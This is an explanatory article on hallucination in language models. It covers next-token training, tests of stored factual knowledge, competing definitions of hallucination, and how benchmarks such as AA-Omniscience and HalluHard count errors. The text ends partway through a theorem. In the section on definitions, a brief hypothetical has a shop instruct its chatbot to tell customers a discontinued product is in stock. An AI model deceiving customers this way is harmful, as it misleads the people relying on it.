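# Hallucination in Pre-Trained Language Models: Why Fluent Text Can Be False, and What the Study of Stored Knowledge Offers

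## What a pre-trained language model is, and what it means for it to know a fact

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes new text by choosing likely words one after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models trained on enormous collections of documents. Their sentences are nearly always grammatical and relevant, but some are false. Researchers use the word hallucination for fluent, plausible output that states something false as fact.

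*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which three popular chatbots were asked on 9 May 2025 for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web, so each answer came from the model alone. All three titles are plausible for a thesis in that field, and ChatGPT had the right university and missed the year by one. The example shows the form of the error but doesn't indicate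 how often newer models make it.

### Predicting the next token

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into fragments. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. They think this helps explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds the name contains.

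Given the tokens so far, a typical language model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives a probability for the whole of it:

p(w₁, w₂, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

During pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. They minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, the loss for a token is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01, and almost zero when p is close to 1.

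The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that seven in ten documents continue a phrase one way and three in ten another way, and nothing earlier in the documents predicts which. The model then minimizes its loss by assigning the continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whichever one is true. The loss formula has no term for truth, so truth affects these probabilities only to the extent that people write true things more often than false ones.

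Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that language models produce falsehoods because they generate text word by word and can reach a point where no true continuation is left. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, so statistically the procedure is no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. If the text is a question, the continuation may be an answer, but it may also be more questions, as on a quiz sheet. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and tested their factual recall, and for this reason it turned every question into an unfinished statement. "What TV network does Funny or Die Presents air on?" became "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network", and the model had to supply the next words.

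Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. They train it further on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score highly with human raters or an automatic grader. The three chatbots in the dissertation example were all assistants. Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that the model gave to its answers agreed well with how often the answers were right. Afterwards, they agreed less well. Much of the research on stored facts uses base models, often small ones, so its results may not hold for assistants.

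### Inside the transformer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Take the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of", and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. The model starts by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; the version of Llama 2 that Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, studied has 32. Each layer updates each token's vector by addition. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, leaving out the index for the token:

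h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l−1) is the vector entering layer l, and h(l) is the vector leaving it. a(l) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Since each layer only adds to the vector it receives, researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention heads and feed-forward layers, so researchers can ask which of these outputs pushed the model towards a particular answer.

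An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it scores how well that token matches itself and each earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings in a weighted mix of information from those positions. In the example, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "of". The vector for "of" initially contains no information about Paris, and only attention can bring that information over.

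The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It computes m(l) only from h(l−1) + a(l), the vector at that position after attention has added its part. Any information it adds must therefore come from its own weights, which is one reason many researchers have looked for stored facts there.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "of" with every entry in the vocabulary, about 32,000 of them in Llama 2, and gives each a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores z into probabilities:

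p(token j) = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

A separate procedure picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position.

Softmax always yields probabilities that add up to one, so some token always has the highest probability, even when the earlier layers have supplied almost no information about the subject of the sentence. The model has no separate output for a missing fact. It produces "I don't know" only if the tokens in that phrase score higher than the names, dates and titles that usually follow a factual question.

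### What counts as knowing a fact

Researchers call the factual information in a model's weights its parametric knowledge, as opposed to information from a user's prompt or a search tool. How much parametric knowledge a model has of a given fact depends heavily on its training text. The *LMEnt* models answered only 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test about some 11,000 entities of varying fame, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together in the training data.

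To count facts, researchers need a uniform format, and they usually use triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned such triples into a test that the field still uses. They wrote one sentence template for each relation, filled in the subject, and left the object blank. They count a model as knowing the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can complete "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence". The 2024 survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* defines mastery of a piece of knowledge in much the same way, as answering correctly when the key word is missing.

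The strongest model that Petroni and colleagues tested was BERT-large, a 2018 model that Google pre-trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations, its first choice was right 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences stating them scored 33.8%, and many people concluded from the close result that language models store many facts. But a baseline that ignored the subject and always named the most frequent objects for the relation scored 22.0%, only about ten points below BERT-large.

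BERT-large's errors resemble the invented dissertation titles in that the model generally predicted an object of the right type. The composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence, but BERT-large ranked Rome first as his birthplace, followed by Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna.

One correct completion is weak evidence of knowledge, partly because it may depend on the wording. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) measured how common this is, using ParaRel, a collection of 328 phrasings for 38 relations. The models chose only among plausible objects for each relation, which made the test easier. BERT-large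 was right 48.1% of the time with the standard template, and it gave the same answer to two phrasings of the same question 61.1% of the time. The share of these facts it can be said to know is 65.7% if one phrasing that produces the right object is enough, but 29.5% if every phrasing must.

Some of BERT's correct answers do not come from stored facts, so the scores Petroni and colleagues reported may not be a lower bound on what it knows. They had argued that the scores were a lower bound because the results depend on the template, just as a database returns nothing if the user types the wrong name for a relation. They also conceded that BERT might have picked up which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, noticed that the smaller BERT model correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but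 gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The model was apparently guessing the language from the name. They then removed the questions whose answer appears in the subject (such as who makes the Apple Watch) and those where BERT associated a person's first or last name with the correct answer. BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

BERT is history by now, and one might hope that bigger models left this behind. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, found the same problem in generative models. They went back to 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, completes correctly and that researchers had used widely to study how a model recalls facts. In 510 cases the answer probably rested on a shortcut such as the sound of a name, and in 365 the subject was so obscure that the model was unlikely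 to have memorised the fact. (The two groups may overlap.)

They also put made-up people into the templates. GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2 often gave the same birthplace or nationality for such a person across five or more phrasings. Adding paraphrases therefore does not fully repair the fill-in-the-blank test, because agreement across phrasings rules out a random pick but not a shortcut based on the name. Saynova and colleagues count a completion as exact recall only if it is correct, stable across phrasings, free of the known shortcuts, and about a subject popular enough that the model probably saw it often. They measure popularity by Wikipedia page views, which are only a stand-in for what the model saw in training.

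Philosophers have long argued about what a true answer needs before it counts as knowledge, and Fierro and colleagues apply several of their proposals to language models. On one account, the model must hold the proposition with high confidence relative to the alternatives, and must also hold everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. No person meets that standard either, if it is taken literally. A more practical version requires only the relevant consequences, so a model that knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also get his league and place of residence right. Other accounts consider how the answer was reached and exclude true beliefs reached by luck. The correct answer about Jean Marais would fail that test. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two professions prefer different definitions,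 so readers of this literature need to check which test is behind each use of "know".

A wrong completion doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, either. In the tests by Petroni and colleagues, BERT-large ranked the right object among its top ten choices in around 60% of cases, nearly twice as often as it ranked it first. Some of that is guesswork again, since any list of ten large Italian cities will probably include Florence. But Elazar and colleagues could draw out some facts with one phrasing and not another, which suggests that the weights held something the standard question failed to reach. The same doubt applies to the three invented titles for Kalai's dissertation. The models may never have stored the real title, or they may have stored it and failed to produce it.

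## What counts as a hallucination, and how it is counted

Everyone in the field would call the three invented dissertation titles hallucinations, but researchers agree less about other cases. Two researchers can agree that an answer is true and still disagree about whether the model hallucinated it, because one checks answers against the world and the other checks them against a document or the model's training data.

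### From computer vision to news summaries

Engineers in computer vision produced hallucinations on purpose. "Face hallucination" programs sharpen a small, blurred picture of a face by adding plausible detail. The term goes back to a 1986 doctoral thesis by Eric Mjolsness. In machine translation, the word came to mean a fault. In 2017, for example, Google researchers used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Such translations could be perfectly good English, so readers could detect the fault only by comparing them with the source.

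Many later definitions descend from work on summarisation, where the source is a whole document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that condense a BBC news article into one sentence. By their definition, a summary contains a hallucination if the article does not support some stretch of its words. Paraphrases are allowed, and so is anything a reader could infer from the article. They then distinguish two types:

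- An intrinsic hallucination uses material from the article but misrepresents it.
- An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article does not contain.

One of the articles reported that the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith had won his party's primary for the London mayoral election and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination because it combines Khan and the office of mayor, which both appear in the article, into a claim the article doesn't support. Another system wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions no Nigel, so the name is an extrinsic hallucination. A third system, built on an early GPT model, dated the election to 2016. This is also extrinsic because the article doesn't give the year, although the year is correct.

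Maynez and colleagues call a true addition of this kind a factual hallucination, because they define hallucination by comparing the summary only with the article. The phrase sounds like a contradiction to anyone who knows the word "hallucination" from chatbots.

To measure how common each type was, they took 500 articles and collected five summaries of each, four from different systems and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each summary and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong as well as unsupported. The systems are now obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic".

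That paper's title refers to a second distinction, between faithfulness and factuality. An output is faithful if everything in it follows from the source, and factual if everything in it is true. The year 2016 is factual but not faithful, while a careful summary of a mistaken article can be faithful without being factual. In 2020 researchers had not agreed on whether a summary may include true information that does not follow from the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they improve the summary, much as a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji and colleagues, also allows that they could improve summaries.

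Ji and colleagues also reworded the definitions of the two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can't be verified from the source. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) repeats their examples. If the source says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the summary says China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the source doesn't mention this, the hallucination is extrinsic, and the claim may well be true.

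The new wording moves some cases from one type to the other. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" misuses material from the article without contradicting it, so it is intrinsic under the 2020 definition and extrinsic under the survey's. Comparing counts of the two types across papers therefore requires checking which instructions the annotators had.

### When there is no document to check against

When a chatbot answers a question about Adam Kalai's dissertation using only its weights, there is no source article for the answer to be faithful to. Researchers have dealt with this in two ways.

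Many researchers started to check answers against real-world facts. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it described hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true". A survey by Huang and colleagues (2023) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the output contradicts real-world facts or fabricates them, and failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the user's instructions, the context or its own logic. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations most briefly, as plausible falsehoods.

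Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, think this was a mistake. They keep the old terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, but change what the output is compared with. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, meaning the prompt and any documents in it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. They treat factuality, or correctness about the world, as a separate problem.

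They give two reasons for separating hallucination from factuality. First, judging factuality requires an authority outside the model to settle what is true, and such an authority can be hard to find or controversial. Checking consistency with the training data and the prompt doesn't require one, at least in principle. Second, the remedies differ. A model will hallucinate less if it abstains when unsure, though it won't know any more, while letting it look things up will produce more correct answers, which someone may still need to check. Augenstein and colleagues (2024) had already argued for this distinction, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts it, testing answers written from retrieved documents separately from answers that a model gives from memory.

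In practice, it is hard to check a model's output against its training data because outsiders can rarely search that data. Bang and colleagues instead generate questions from Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that nearly every advanced model has trained on Wikipedia. To test for invention, they also ask about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The right response is to say that the thing does not exist or to decline to answer. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may have learned something from another source that disagrees with Wikipedia, so a conflict with the article doesn't prove a conflict with the training data.

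Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of groundedness, meaning that neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in its prompt support the output. Since they can't inspect parametric knowledge directly, they require models to cite sources and then check whether those sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them. This makes the definition testable but changes what the test measures, because a true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination.

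The choice matters less in theoretical work. Kalai and colleagues mention "not grounded in the training data" as a common alternative to their own definition and show that their mathematical result covers both. They assume that the training data contain no errors, so any error a model makes is also ungrounded. Real training data contain many errors, so a false statement can be grounded in the data.

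### Hard cases

The table applies the two main definitions to six awkward cases.

| Case | Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | Inconsistent with training data or prompt (Bang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky correct guess | No | Yes, if "inconsistent" includes "unsupported" |
| Misconception copied from training data | Yes | No |
| Fact that has gone out of date | Yes | No |
| Fiction the user asked for | No | Yes, if taken literally |
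| Deliberate lie | Yes | Depends on the prompt |
| Nonsense | No | Usually |

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model that guesses like this will occasionally give the right date, producing a true answer in the same way as the false ones. Bang and colleagues say that hallucinated content can be true, which suggests that they would count a lucky guess as a hallucination. Their wording leaves some doubt, though, because a correct date that is missing from the training data doesn't contradict anything in that data.

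Dziri and colleagues (2023) avoid the ambiguity. According to Šekrst, they count a response as a hallucination if it cannot be fully verified against its source, even if parts of it are true. Their definition also includes unsupported opinions and emotions. Šekrst's example is the Bing chatbot's declaration of love to the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, which few people would call a factual error.

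A language model that imitates human text can repeat the false beliefs it contains. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests for this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they hold a false belief. In the original experiments, the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are now outdated, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training now reduces errors of this type, including conspiracy theories.

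A model that repeats a misconception hallucinates under the falsehood definition but not under the training-data definition, because the training data support what it wrote. Bang and colleagues therefore say that people often mistake TruthfulQA for a hallucination test when it measures factuality. They also consider it no longer a good test, because its questions are now in training data, some of its official answers are wrong, and its scoring penalises models too heavily.

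Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The model answers Tokyo, but the correct answer is Paris. Bang and colleagues call this a factuality problem, not a hallucination. They also describe a prompt that includes a document with a false location for the 2024 Games and asks what the document says. If the model answers Paris, they count that as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input, even though it is true.

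**Requested fiction.** A short story describes invented people but is not presented as fact, so Kalai and colleagues exempt it when they say that an assistant should not state confident falsehoods. The training-data definition has no explicit exemption for fiction and, read literally, counts any original story as a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, writing that open-ended generation requires a model to hallucinate.

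Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to lie to customers by saying that a discontinued product is still in stock. This counts as a hallucination if the term means a plausible falsehood, whatever the reason the model made the statement. If the term means output that is inconsistent with the prompt or training data, the lie doesn't count when compared with the prompt, because the shop put the claim there. Both definitions count a false claim that contradicts the training data and that the model makes without being told to, even if the model could have produced the truth. Training a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge therefore won't reduce hallucinations that ignorance didn't cause.

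The survey by Ji and colleagues explicitly defines hallucination to include nonsensical text. Kalai and colleagues leave nonsense out because the best current models rarely produce it, but they show that their main theorem still holds if it is counted as another type of error.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning mistakes count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues classify the wrong count of Ds in DEEPSEEK as an intrinsic hallucination, because the answer contradicts the prompt. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors, such as writing 1 + 1 = 3, because they want a separate test for them. They exclude errors caused by stale or skewed training data and failed searches for the same reason.

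The falsehood definition is easier to apply in research on stored facts, because a completion of "Dante was born in" can be marked right or wrong without searching trillions of words of training text. But it counts inventions, copied errors and outdated facts together. A model that has accurately stored a false statement from its training text may get the same score as one that has stored nothing, although changing the stored fact could help only the first.

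### The dispute over the name

In people, a hallucination is a false perception, but a language model that invents a thesis title hasn't perceived anything. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but warn that the model's error differs fundamentally from the human experience. Šekrst adds that, so far, no mental state or subjective experience corresponds to the model's error. Other critics worry about blame, including the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who complains that the term makes plain errors sound like odd quirks of the system.

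A popular alternative is "confabulation", the term neurologists use when patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with invented events, without meaning to deceive. It arguably fits false answers about facts better, since the error is one of recall rather than perception and the result is often fluent and detailed. But it still describes a computer program in terms of a human disorder. It also suggests that a gap caused the error, which is wrong when the model is repeating a misconception it learned.

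*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" in a narrower, technical sense, for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each token. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave are an example. The term excludes misconceptions that the model repeats every time and consistent reasoning mistakes.

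This version can be measured. Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups:

entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

If every answer means the same thing, there is one group with probability 1 and the entropy is 0. Three different, equally likely dates give an entropy of log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. A high value suggests that the answer may be arbitrary, but a low value shows only that the model is consistent, so the method misses errors the model makes every time.

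Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the medical metaphors "hallucination" and "confabulation" in favor of "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care about the truth enough to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care either way. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", since their basic task is to produce likely text. On this view, the medical metaphors wrongly suggest that a system that normally tracks the truth has broken down, when the same process generates both true and false sentences.

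The claim that models are indifferent to truth is sound as a description of pre-training, where the loss has no term for truth. It is less convincing for current assistants, because developers post-train them partly to stop them stating falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answer is correct. One could also object that "indifference" attributes a human attitude to models, just as "hallucination" attributes perception to them. Hicks and colleagues anticipate this objection by separating "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't. They claim only that chatbots produce at least the soft kind.

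A more practical problem with "bullshit" is that it doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers. If a model is indifferent to truth, its correct answers are bullshit too, so the label can't be used to calculate an error rate. "Undesirable output", which Emily M. Bender and Nanna Inie proposed in 2026, avoids the human comparison but also covers insults and broken code. Meanwhile, "hallucination" has become part of ordinary English, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in 2023.

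### How the denominator changes the rate

Even researchers who agree on which answers are hallucinations can report very different rates, because they divide by different totals. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its 10 wrong answers are 10% of all questions, 14.3% of the 70 it attempted, and 25% of the 40 it did not answer correctly. The table adds two more invented models.

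| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong as share of all questions | Wrong as share of attempts | Wrong as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14.3% | 25% |
| B | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% | 50% | 5.3% |

The share of all questions helps users estimate how many false answers to expect from a similar set of questions. The share of attempts indicates how far they can trust an answer once they have it. The share of questions not answered correctly measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, when it can't give the right one.

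The third rate can be high even for models that answer most questions correctly. Model B makes only five mistakes, but it never abstains, so it scores 100%. The rate can also get worse when a model learns more. If model A learned the answers to 20 of the questions on which it now abstains, it would have 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 abstentions. Its rate would double from 25% to 50%, even though it gave no more wrong answers. Model C answers very few questions correctly and gets half of those it attempts wrong, yet it does very well by this measure.

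Errors in longer answers can be counted by answer or by statement. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a biography with one or more falsehoods as an error, but note that it would be natural to consider how many it contains. If each statement independently had a 5% chance of being false, about 64% of biographies with 20 statements would contain at least one falsehood, so a developer could report an error rate of 5% or 64% for the same model. One weakness of counting statements is that a model can improve its score by writing less and sticking to safe remarks.

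### AA-Omniscience

One current test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), uses the denominator that produced 25% for model A. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built it to measure what models can recall without search tools or documents. Software generated the questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and engineering, and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Each question has a short, exact answer. Models are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

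A second language model grades every answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The hallucination rate is then:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Most tests reward only correct answers, which encourages guessing. Jackson and colleagues therefore also report an index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that answered no questions would score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

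Their early results show why the hallucination rate needs to be read together with accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Grok 4, from xAI, answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 64%. Haiku abstained more often, which was sensible, but the answers it did give were less trustworthy. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the 84% of questions it didn't get right, or about 22% of all questions, which is more than it answered correctly. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, against 50% of Grok 4's.

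In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, which covers 42 topics with 3,000 questions rather than 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected others, and added new ones. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, a different model leads on each of three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (correct minus incorrect), 54. Carbon also has the second-lowest hallucination rate, 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it must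 have answered fewer than half the questions correctly and reached its 4% rate largely by not answering.

Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 at the setting where it reaches 68% accuracy, so it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A journalist could truthfully report that it was the most accurate model on the test, or that it hallucinated on more than two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

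### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed their test around long conversations because models had little room left to improve on many older tests. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and about 3% of the answers in the test's key are probably wrong. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 family models reach a hallucination rate of around 1% even without search.

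HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For these three subjects, an automatic judge extracts individual claims from the answers and searches the web for the cited sources. It reads the sources' full text, including PDFs, whereas earlier judges relied on search snippets. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source can't be found or doesn't support the content. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper actually requires answers that do not change over time.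 To limit costs, the judge checks at most five claims per answer in 100 of the conversations on each subject. The rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the judge could check.

For programming, the judge instead looks for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist, and a single one makes the whole response count as a hallucination. The overall score averages the three claim rates with this response rate, so it is neither a share of claims nor a share of responses.

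On HalluHard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with web search. Both companies have since released newer models, so these figures describe the systems of early 2026 at best. GPT-5 scored 71.8%, or 64.8% with reasoning, far above the 1% that models in its family can reach on LongFact. Much of the gap is probably because HalluHard's questions cover more obscure material and answers must include citations.

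Search mostly helped models find real sources. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 cited sources that didn't check out for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. The share of claims whose content lacked support also fell, from 83.9% to 29.5%, but remained far higher than the share with bad sources. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, over half the claims still had unsupported content with search. Search didn't help Opus 4.5 on programming, where its score worsened slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

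Mistakes also carried over between turns, since the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower.

To test the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with their consensus 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two postgraduates agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about support. The judge's agreement is respectable, but it differed from the consensus on roughly one in eight of those decisions, which leaves room for error when two models score within a few points of each other. The check also covered only one of the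 four subjects.

Opus 4.5's 30% on HalluHard and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that models improved sevenfold in eight months or that Google's model is seven times as reliable as Anthropic's. HalluHard tested older models, and it mostly counts claims in long answers, while AA-Omniscience counts short answers to single questions. Opus 4.5 reached 30% with web search, which AA-Omniscience doesn't allow. HalluHard also counts a true claim with a faulty citation as an error, while AA-Omniscience doesn't require citations.

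The denominators also differ. HalluHard includes supported claims in its denominator, so a model can lower its rate by making more of them. AA-Omniscience leaves correct answers out of the calculation. An "I don't know" response lowers a model's AA-Omniscience rate, but on HalluHard's citation questions, a reply with no claims to check is not counted.

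## Why training on text alone produces fluent falsehoods

A model can learn how to write a date from the millions of sentences that contain one, but it can learn a particular person's birthday only from sentences about that person, and there may be one such sentence or none. Other people's birthdays don't help, because birthdays follow no pattern. Much of the information in a biography is similarly arbitrary, so a model can learn the form of a statement far more easily than its content.

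Suppose a model has learned the format of a birthday but doesn't know anyone's. For each name, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. It always writes a valid date but is right only 1 time in 365. Its loss is log₂(365), or about 8.5 bits per date. A model that had learned nothing would be choosing among some 32,000 tokens at each step, for a loss of about 15 bits per token, or 30 bits for a two-token date. Learning the format alone therefore removes over two thirds of the loss on birthdays.

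Abstaining would increase the training loss. Suppose the training documents always continue with a date, and the model moves nine tenths of its probability to "I don't know". Each date then has a tenth of its former probability, which adds log₂(10), about 3.3 bits, to the loss on each of those documents. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that people rarely start writing a factual statement and then break off to admit they have no idea. A model trained to match their text will rarely do so either.

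Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended. But if a program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind, they will nearly always be false. Pre-training optimises a model to predict the next word, as the keyboard does, and developers then use it to write whole sentences.

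Assistants make similar-looking errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed successor to their 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both answers have the right initials but are wrong. Claude's answer, an investment fund, didn't match the letters. One real expansion is Production Guild of Great Britain.

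### The Is-It-Valid problem

The birthday example suggests that a model will write falsehoods wherever it can't tell them from truths. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this by comparing writing valid text with recognising it.

They divide a finite set of plausible strings into the valid strings, V, and the errors, E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible string with at least one falsehood. The training text follows a probability distribution, p, that gives no probability to errors. The trained model is another distribution over the same strings, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

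Next they define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A classifier has to label each string as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this job: it labels a string valid if p̂ for that string is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise labels it an error. Its misclassification rate is err_iiv. The theorem, which holds for any model and any error-free training distribution, is:

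err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to all strings above the threshold with the total probability the training distribution gives them.

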